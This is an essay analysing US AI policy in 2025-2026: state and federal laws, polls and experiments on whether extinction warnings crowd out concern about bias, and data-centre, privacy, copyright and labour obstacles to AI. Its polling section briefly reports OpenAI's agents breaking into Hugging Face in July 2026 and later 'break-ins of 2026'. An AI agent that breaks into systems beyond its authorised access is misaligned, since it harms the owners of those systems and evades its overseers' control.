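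In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a group of lawyers to challenge state AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that in March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal law would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. Colorado had already repealed its law by then, as Sequeira (2026) noted in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

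The Justice Department's intervention against Colorado was the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law, according to Tech Times. The department argued that companies could prevent unequal outcomes only by treating people differently because of race or sex, which the Constitution forbids. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the law promoted a "radical, far left worldview". The department could have chosen California's SB 53, which had been in force for almost four months, so the subject of the Colorado act probably mattered. But the choice may also reflect that xAI had already filed a lawsuit the department could join and that Colorado's deadline was close.

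None of these executive actions is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state's law. The actions can still make legislators cautious, especially where a governor already has doubts.

### Trump rejects a slowdown

The administration also opposed laws about catastrophic risk, even when a Republican proposed them. Utah representative Doug Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, much as SB 53 does. In a February 2026 letter, the White House told the state senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it did not get past the Senate. The letter probably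 contributed to its failure. Fiefia has said he will bring the bill back.

In September, Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow and asked for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. When reporters asked Trump about this two days later, he said guardrails were possible but that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force*. The next day he wrote on social media that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX" and that whoever won the AI race would win everything, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*.

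David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told companies that they were free to slow down if their models scared them, but should not expect the government to let them form a cartel. He also suspected them of wanting an official approval system that would protect them from lawsuits if their products caused damage.

Individual companies could still pause after Trump's rejection. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models a week later, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November. A joint pause could delay frontier AI development for longer, but without an exemption from competition law, the companies' lawyers have reason to worry that agreeing to one would be illegal. Trump may therefore have blocked the most effective restraint on offer, although the companies might not have agreed to it.

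On 29 September, about two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it does not require anyone to delay training or a release. It resembles the promises seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023, which included outside testing before release. The accord might still cause an occasional delay, because a bad audit could embarrass a company into waiting.

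### Congress and the states

Congress has so far refused to cancel state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. A House draft of June 2026 proposed a three-year ban in exchange for federal rules, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators signed a letter against such a ban. Fiefia, one of them, later said that three years is a very long time in AI.

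In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. As introduced, it would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal with. It would not affect general laws or rules for users of AI, so most protections against discrimination would survive. The leading bill in Congress would therefore displace mainly laws about catastrophe, although federal officials have attacked fairness laws most openly.

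In November, Trahan proposed changing that bill to let states keep any law stricter than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may proceed without Obernolte, and that the new version would add audit requirements for AI that helps to build its successors. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027, so a stricter federal law is now more likely to reach a vote. Trump could veto it, and the Democrats' 56 Senate seats are well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto.

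### Did the campaigns create their own opponents?

Each campaign provoked some of the opposition it faced. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal Biden's executive order, saying it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. The order's sections on discrimination may therefore have contributed to the repeal of its reporting rules for frontier models, much as one LessWrong commenter had feared in 2022.

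The campaign driven by fear of catastrophe has attracted opponents with more money. In August 2025 investors and technology executives, among them the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Spending on this scale can discourage legislators without strong opinions about AI from supporting such laws. It also shows that some in the industry would pay a good deal to prevent these laws or stricter ones that might follow.

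Opponents have undone more of the legal gains made by fairness campaigns than of those made by campaigns about AI doom. Colorado dropped the duty to prevent discrimination from its law, while California kept SB 53. But California had less to undo, because Newsom had vetoed a stricter version before Trump took office. Industry lobbying had already weakened that version, and the RAISE Act lost its ban on dangerous releases in negotiations with a Democratic governor. Even without a hostile president, both campaigns would probably have ended up with milder laws than they wanted.

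A campaign could have sped AI up on balance only if its opponents removed obstacles that would have existed without it. Weaker federal enforcement of disparate-impact law is one possible example, since that doctrine is older than the campaigns. But the administration opposed the doctrine in housing and schools as well as software, and would probably have relaxed enforcement anyway. Trump also had reasons independent of either campaign to favour fast AI development, above all competition with China.

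## Does fear of doom change what the public wants, and does it displace concern about bias?

Since 2023, most Americans have told pollsters that they want AI to slow down. Extinction warnings may have helped create that majority. They may also have weakened fairness campaigns, if people who worry about extinction pay less attention to biased software. Critics often claim that fear of extinction displaces concern about bias, but few have tested the claim.

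### What doom headlines do to readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from the first half of 2024. They had 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 British people in the second experiment. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style uniform, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times.

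Everyone then rated what AI might do. The table shows how the doom headlines changed the average rating. A star marks a result that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests, since some will seem to show an effect by chance.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
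| AI's capability to cause present harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read about doom became somewhat more worried about it, but when Study 3 repeated the question on a ten-point scale, the effect was no longer significant after the correction.

The only sign of crowding out is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 was larger and found a slight rise, so the fall may have been due to chance. But half the people in Study 2 were British and everyone in Study 3 was American, so a small effect in Britain remains possible.

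In Study 1, doom headlines also made people more worried about present harms. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as support for the general rule in its title. The evidence is too weak for that rule, because the increase was smaller and no longer significant in Study 3. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made the narrower claim that discussing long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present problems.

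These ratings cannot settle whether fear of doom displaces concern about bias, because participants could give every danger a high score, while editors and legislators have limited space and time. The control group also read nothing, so the comparison does not show what happens when a newspaper prints a story about extinction instead of one about bias. And people who rate a danger higher do not necessarily want AI to slow down.

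### An evening at Harvard

A longer and more personal warning may be more persuasive than five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and then the audience asked questions.

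Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered surveys both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50% to 70%. The median overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so in that part of the scale it could move only in jumps of about 20 points. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it, and 54 gave the same answer.

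The study had no control group, so some people may have changed their answers just because they had thought about the question for an hour. Others may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and was already far more worried than most experts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% to a similar question. Unlike the Harvard question, it did not tell them to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

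The effect depended on what people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. These groups are tiny, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, warnings will change fewer minds as more people become familiar with them. Kestin and Soares did not ask about bias or whether AI should slow down.

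### How many people want slower AI

The AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey did cover slowing down AI. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports these answers from 1,099 American adults surveyed between May and July 2023.

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI development | "It's too fast" | 48.9% |
| Public campaigns to slow AI development | Agree | 71.3% |
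| Government regulation that slows AI development | Agree | 71.0% |
| A six-month pause, with the case in favour | Support | 69.1% |
| A six-month pause, put from the critics' point of view | Support | 65.9% |
| A ban on data centres big enough to train AI smarter than humans | Support | 64.4% |
| A ban on general AI smarter than humans | Support | 62.9% |

Only 2.5% thought AI development was too slow. But answers depended a good deal on how the question was asked. About seven in ten agreed with a statement that proposed slowing AI, while fewer than half said AI was too fast when they could also choose "It's fine" or "Not sure". Some people probably agree with any statement a survey presents. For example, 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and 57.2% agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. These shares total more than 100%, so at least 5% must have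 agreed with both.

Describing the AI pause from its critics' point of view lowered support by only about three points, within the survey's usual margin of error. The other questions in a survey may matter more. Support for a ban on sentient AI (AI that can feel happiness or suffering) was 61.5% in one 2023 AIMS survey and 69.5% in a slightly later one that asked more about risks to humans.

Later polls also found majorities for caution. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans preferred keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Someone who cared only about privacy could also have chosen the rules, so the result does not show that fear of extinction was the reason. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence, reported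 that 64% of Americans thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed.

The extinction warnings probably did not create these majorities. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT and well before the letters of 2023, 57.7% of Americans already supported a ban on sentient AI. Forecasters had predicted about 24%. Support rose by only four points by spring 2023, and the rise was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, but people had also had several months to try ChatGPT and read about it, which may also have raised concern.

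All of these polls were taken before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That incident could have changed public opinion more than any letter did, so polls from 2023 or 2025 are a poor guide to what people have wanted since.

### Which dangers people put first

Most people think extinction is less likely than the ordinary harms of AI. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's third study rated AI as less capable of causing existential harm than present harm, and less likely to do so. Bias, misinformation and job losses were among their main worries even after they had read about doom.

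*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 400 registered American voters and 120 AI experts about 18 possible harms. Both groups thought that catastrophes such as the collapse of civilisation were much less likely than economic harms or ethical ones such as loss of privacy, but would do much more damage. Voters considered AI risks in general more likely and more damaging than the experts did, and more of them wanted AI development to slow down or pause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wrote to 8,000 researchers to find the 120 experts, who may therefore not be typical of their field.

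The two studies disagree about how much damage each kind of harm would do. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought that existential and present harms would have about the same impact if they happened. They probably gave high scores to anything that sounded serious, which left little room on the ten-point scale to rate human extinction above biased software.

Some polls find about as much concern about AI bias as about job losses. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 56% of American adults were extremely or very concerned about AI causing job losses, and 55% about biased decisions. In the 2023 AIMS survey, 51.5% were concerned that AI would end the human race, but that figure includes people who were only "somewhat" concerned, so comparing it directly with the Pew figures would make extinction seem a much more pressing worry than it was.

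The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 also contains no ranking, since it calls extinction risk a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war. In a national poll that July, 70% of voters agreed with it. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024, compared with 93% of the book talk's audience before the talk began. None of these respondents had to say what they would give up to reduce the risk.

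### The dispute over distraction

The economist Daron Acemoglu argued for putting AI's present harms first in the Washington Post in July 2021. According to MIT News's summary, he said that AI was already affecting jobs, criminal justice and democratic debate, and that its uses needed oversight. He advised people to recognise those harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence".

Scott Alexander quoted that advice in his reply, Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He objected that AI can be dangerous now and still become more dangerous later, just as climate change is already contributing to wildfires and could still cause famine in 2100. He also thought that work on present and future dangers overlaps. Methods that reveal how a parole algorithm reaches its decisions might one day help researchers detect whether an advanced AI is hiding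 its goals.

Alexander also doubted that AI was eliminating many jobs, the harm Acemoglu had discussed at most length. A paper Acemoglu co-wrote found that workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs, but found no discernible effect on employment across whole occupations or industries. In *Harms of AI* (2021), Acemoglu acknowledged that there was no conclusive evidence that the harms he described were imminent or substantial. So in 2021, some of the harms described as present were partly predictions too.

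Alexander's argument refutes the claim that present dangers make future ones unreal, but not the claim about crowding out, because one real danger can draw attention away from another. He admitted that he tended to put down research on the risks of existing AI, which is a small piece of evidence for crowding out, though he said most people worried about superintelligence did not share this attitude.

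Acemoglu has since changed his view of what AI can do. In 2021 he wrote that AI could do nothing close to true reasoning. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that anyone who still considered AI a "stochastic parrot" had their head in the sand. He praised its mathematical proofs but still worried about job losses.

In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) make the distraction argument more directly. They argue that extinction gets disproportionate weight because it makes good headlines, and that technology executives have a conflict of interest when they lead public debates about ethics. Nancy Jecker said in the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* that most people in the industry need not fear that a biased algorithm will refuse them a job or a loan. The group still wants extinction risk to be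 considered, but together with other concerns.

The bioethicists' figures do not show that distraction has happened. They cite a count in which industry researchers produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022, but industry researchers may well be writing about bias. They also complain that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from AI's benefits in medicine. If so, extinction warnings could slow adoption in hospitals, but the bioethicists do not measure this either.

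Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie explain in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* how fear of extinction could crowd out concern about other AI harms. People and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a dramatic subject can take over a public debate. But extinction could instead draw attention from subjects unrelated to AI, and people who start reading about one danger of AI may go on to read about others.

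Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distract people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each step and offers a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment made people worry about extinction.

### Attention, money and laws after 2023

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions could still shift their attention even though individuals in the experiments did not. Extinction warnings suddenly became prominent in the spring of 2023. If they crowded out fairness work, then attention, grants or laws should have moved away from it soon afterwards.

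By contrast, Google searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and copyright were all more common after that spring than between ChatGPT's launch and the first letter. Searches for autonomous weapons fell. ChatGPT had increased interest in everything to do with AI, so a fairer comparison adjusts for general interest in the subject. With that adjustment, more searches about extinction were associated with slightly fewer for "AI ethics" and copyright, and more for the Algorithmic Justice League, a fairness campaign group. Most other topics showed no clear change. The adjustment is crude because it cannot account for other news that affected the searches.

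The Twitter followings of Emily Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan, all critics of extinction warnings, jumped at about that time. Reporters covering the warnings may have wanted someone to dispute them, which gave these critics a chance to talk about present harms. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature*, to which *Big bang, low bar* replies, urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

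Grants to fairness groups also grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. The foundation's yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. There was no sign that funding collapsed, though it might have grown faster without the extinction warnings, and foundations often decide on grants many months in advance.

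The clearest case of crowding out is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Three of its four discussions of risk covered subjects related to extinction, and only one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that they did not mean to belittle bias or job losses, but that existing international bodies and national laws were better placed to deal with them. That division of labour is sensible if those bodies do the work. A House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

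American policymakers addressed both subjects. President Biden's executive order, signed two days before the summit, covered discrimination as well as very large models, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. Fairness laws such as Colorado's have done badly since, but fear of extinction is probably not the reason, because the Trump administration opposed laws about catastrophic risk too.

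On this evidence, extinction warnings took over part of an international summit but did not reduce public concern about bias or visibly reduce the money or legislation devoted to it. But most of the figures on attention and money end in 2023. Since then, regulators with small staffs may have had to choose between working on bias and working on other AI risks, especially after the break-ins of 2026 gave them urgent security work.

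### From polls to votes

People can agree with a survey statement without caring much about the issue. In the AIMS survey, 72.4% agreed that the safety of AI is one of the most important issues in the world today. But 29.8% also said that the welfare of robots and AI systems is one of the most important social issues, and it is hard to believe that three in ten Americans would choose a candidate on that basis.

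A politician has to consider how many people would change their vote over an issue. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, suppose 70,000 want slower AI, but only 2% of them (1,400) would change their vote over it. Another 20,000 want faster AI, perhaps because their jobs depend on it, and 10% of them (2,000) would. A candidate who sides with the majority loses 600 more votes than she gains. Donations from the industry-backed fund Leading the Future can add to the advantage of supporting faster AI.

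Polls can still predict votes better than everyday behaviour does. As Anthis and colleagues point out, people will vote for compulsory recycling even when few of them recycle voluntarily. Similarly, someone who uses a chatbot every day might vote for a law that slows development of the next one, because giving up the chatbot on their own would achieve nothing.

In September 2026, politicians in both parties treated AI as a serious issue. The Los Angeles Times reported that John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Democrats on a bill about catastrophic risks such as biological weapons. Barack Obama urged Democrats to put AI at the centre of their agenda in Congress and in the campaign before the 2028 presidential primaries. Trump blamed the backlash against AI on a Chinese conspiracy.

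The newspaper also said that the viral extinction warning from Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, prompted Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, though Amodei gave other reasons. If the newspaper is right, the warning influenced a company faster than it could have influenced Congress.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections that November, but this is weak evidence that voters wanted slower AI. The president's party has gained House seats in only two midterm elections since the Second World War, so Republicans would probably have lost ground whatever they had said about AI. Voters who wanted a slowdown also could not easily choose between the parties. Trump rejected a slowdown and the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium, but other Republicans, such as Thune and Anna Paulina Luna, were working across party lines on restrictions.

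Open-ended surveys asking voters which issue decided their vote would be better evidence than the number of seats each party won, but a voter who answered "AI" might have meant jobs, electricity bills or children's use of chatbots. Local votes on data centres are more specific, but people can oppose a data centre without fearing extinction or bias.

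## Do other objections slow AI more than either campaign?

Data centres were on the ballot in 41 local elections in November 2026, and supporters of restrictions won at least 36, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. Few of those voters seem to have been thinking about extinction or biased software. People also obstruct AI to protect their privacy, copyrights or jobs.

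Whether these objections count as AI ethics depends partly on the definition. Häggström includes privacy, intellectual property and energy use among the concerns of AI ethics, and by that definition most of the resulting delays would be due to ethics campaigns. But the people who caused the delays were mostly not campaigning about discrimination.

### How many data centres opponents have stopped

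Several organisations count the American data center projects that local opponents have obstructed. The longest series comes from Data Center Watch, a research firm. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026) gives the firm's figures for 2025 and early 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives those for the next quarter. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) uses a survey of officials, regulatory filings and local media. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports a stricter count by Relae, a climate company.

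| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap News | July–September 2026 | Cancelled after sustained local opposition | – | About $130 billion |
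| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped because of community opposition | 16 | – |

The totals depend heavily on the method. In *Data center cancellations double*, McLaren (2026) values the investments halted between July and September at $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's figure for the same months. Data Center Watch counts delays as well as cancellations, so a project delayed by three months counts as much as a cancelled one. Heatmap thinks its own total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their costs.

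All these figures are based on developers' announced plans, many of which would have failed anyway. Heatmap found that about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were cancelled. That rate may not be unusually high. The Week's *Data centers* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only half of all planned capacity may be completed in the near term, though a project can be late without being cancelled. Measuring the opponents' effect would require comparing the projects they fought with similar projects that nobody fought.

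The counts can also miss part of the effect. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes governments that restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one. If a developer then decides not to apply, there is no project to count.

### What the opponents want

Opponents of data centers mostly talk about electricity bills, water, noise and land. One resident told local media that utility customers, not the developer, pay for infrastructure improvements, according to Fortune (2026). Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that both Democrats and Republicans in Texas worried about an unstable grid, pollution from gas generators and water use during droughts. Betz's *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (2026) lists similar concerns among voters in ten states, along with a wish for local control.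 In a March 2026 Gallup poll, 72% cited the environment or their quality of life, according to *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues.

Some objections to data centres involve race, but they aren't about biased software. New York's governor ordered officials to study whether data centres disproportionately harm disadvantaged communities, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). Critics of Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre say its gas turbines polluted mostly Black communities in Mississippi. These complaints are about unfair treatment, but they would apply equally to other industrial sites, such as a steelworks.

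Fear of extinction is harder to find. In October 2026 people protested against both AI and data centres outside New York's City Hall, so some opponents evidently dislike AI as well as the buildings. Stated motives may also understate how many opponents fear extinction. A planning board can reject a data centre because it is noisy, but has no obvious power to reject one because AI might end humanity, so a resident who fears extinction has a reason to talk about noise. Most Americans in the 2023 AIMS survey supported a ban on the largest AI data centres, before the local backlash grew.

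Researchers could measure this hidden motive, fear of AI, by comparing opposition to AI data centres with opposition to cryptocurrency mines, which also fill large buildings with noisy computers that use a lot of electricity. If residents fought both equally hard, fear of AI would probably explain little of the opposition to data centres.

### The pauses in Texas and New York

Cobler (2026), in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, reports that on 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres that wanted to connect to the state's grid. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, the grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first group study of large power users, known as Batch Zero, and stopped approving the connection of data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. The inclusion of the mines suggests that the state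 was worried about electricity, not AI.

ERCOT had already planned to audit some proposals before Abbott changed the timetable and added requirements, according to *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026). The audit was therefore not entirely a response to protest, and some of the delay might have happened without his order.

The second pause began on 21 September, when Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, eight weeks later, and FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that SpaceX soon received one for a $24 billion project. As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had ended the grid pause. Its audit findings were due on 10 December. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa,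 who takes office in January and has promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new rules.

The Texas pause has less effect than the number of projects caught in it suggests. In August more than 1,800 projects, about 90% of them data centres, were waiting to connect to the Texas grid. Their requests totalled over 474 gigawatts (GW), more than five times the grid's record demand. In June the chairman of the state's utility commission said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

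On 14 July, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres, when Governor Kathy Hochul halted new permits for those of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). One operator, Digital Realty, said this would probably push investment into other states. New York had little of that investment to lose, because the largest data centres were already going elsewhere, according to AP's *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). Maine's legislature passed a similar moratorium in the spring, but the governor vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill.

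After the November elections, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause. Cleanview calculates that these states hold 41% of the capacity that developers plan to build in the United States. Most of the promised pauses would last only until new rules are ready, and some governors will have to negotiate those rules with Republican legislators.

### How much building has slowed

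The best estimate of what the moratoria have delayed comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. It checked each restriction against the records of thousands of projects. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) reports the result: local moratoria and New York's pause were likely to delay about 2.3 GW, while SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to come into service in the United States in 2027. If builders complete 38 GW at a steady rate over the year, then 2.3 GW is

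2.3 / 38 × 365 = 22 days of construction.

Moratoria delay so little because most of them only stop officials from accepting new applications. Projects already approved can go ahead, and a short moratorium may expire before a developer needs a permit. Michigan's 45 moratoria affect almost no planned capacity. In Texas, the city of Brownsville removed the land under SpaceX's site from its limits, so the city's moratorium doesn't apply there.

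The estimate leaves out the Texas permit pause, which could matter much more. Gordon Johnson, an investment adviser, thinks Hinojosa's victory could stall 13 GW, according to CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*. That is about four months of national construction at the rate expected for 2027. But the figure is one analyst's guess, made the day after the election, and developers could build some of the 13 GW elsewhere.

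Construction slowed before the election. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to date the start of each building's foundations and steelwork. Developers started 8.4 GW between July and September, 28% less than in the previous quarter but 55% more than a year earlier. In October they started another 4.6 GW, the second-highest monthly total on record. The drop came during the summer of protests and state pauses, but a quarter's total can also fall because a few very large buildings start a month later. Demand didn't fall, as InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026) reports that North American customers leased a record 13.5 GW from July to September.

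Any effect of local opposition on frontier progress would come late. About 58 GW of capacity is already under construction, and opponents can't stop most of it, so laws passed in 2027 would mainly limit the computing power available some years later. OpenAI has more to lose than most companies because all its planned projects are in states whose new governors supported a pause, according to Cleanview.

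Training is also easier to move than running models for customers, who want quick replies. In *2026 U.S. Midterm Elections to Slow New Data Center Construction* (2026), ABI Research expects large training sites to go to remote places with their own power, to federal land, and to Canada, the Nordic countries and the Gulf. If ABI is right, local opposition will do more to raise the cost of frontier training than to delay it.

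### Privacy

Privacy law has kept finished products from users. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal information to train its models and did not check users' ages. Some users' data had also leaked. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

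Italy lost access to ChatGPT suddenly, for reasons unrelated to what Italian programmers were working on, while neighbouring countries kept it. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used this as a natural experiment, comparing changes in output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, between Italy and other European countries over the same days. In the first version of their paper, which covered more than 8,000 users, Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways around the block rose, as did the use of Tor, a network that can hide a user's location.

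A later version, with more than 36,000 users, found a less dramatic effect. Experienced programmers got less done on routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The results therefore changed a good deal with the sample, and the 50% figure is a poor guide to the effect of a lasting ban. Both versions concern the adoption of AI rather than its development. OpenAI kept developing models throughout the ban and could sell them everywhere else.

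Some later delays in the European Union lasted longer.

| Product | First launch | Launch in the EU | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | March 2023, United States and Britain | July 2023 | Ireland's privacy regulator wanted more information |
| Meta AI, an assistant | September 2023, United States | March 2025 | The same regulator asked Meta not to train on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024, United States | About April 2025 | Apple cited EU competition law |

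The competition rules that Apple complained about covered iPhones but not Macs, and Europeans could use the new features on a Mac from October 2024 if they set it to American English. The law, or Apple's reading of it, therefore probably caused the iPhone delay. But Apple had a dispute with the EU over those rules and may have waited longer than it needed to. The evidence for Bard is weaker because Google opened it to other countries in stages and might not have launched in Europe in March anyway.

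None of these delays slowed frontier progress much. Meta went without some European training data for about a year, but it had plenty of other text.

### Copyright and jobs

Copyright suits can put a small company out of business. Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that made an AI tool for legal research, in 2020. Ross said the case left it unable to raise money, and it closed its service in January 2021, four years before a judge ruled on the main copyright question.

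A frontier developer can survive a much larger copyright claim. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books, about 12% of what it raised from investors that month. Anthropic could have spent the money on chips, but it still released a new model the same month. The judge had also ruled that training on books was legal in itself, so the company did not have to discard its models. A ruling that developers need a licence for everything they train on would threaten frontier progress far more than any settlement so far.

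Opposition to AI over jobs has had its clearest effect in Hollywood. Screenwriters went on strike for 148 days in 2023, mainly over pay but also over AI. Their new contract barred studios from making writers use AI or treating its output as a writer's work when deciding pay and credit. Writers could still use it if the studio agreed. There is little doubt that the union won these terms by stopping production. But the terms slowed AI adoption in one occupation at most, and screenwriting brings AI developers very little of their revenue.

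### Chips and electricity

Shortages would limit AI even if nobody objected to it. Advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to avoid delays. Three companies make nearly all of it. In October 2025, one of them, SK Hynix, said it had already sold all its memory for 2026. In December, another, Micron, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers. A new memory factory takes years to build, so developers cannot end the shortage quickly by spending more. No one seems to have estimated how many months the shortage has delayed the most advanced AI.

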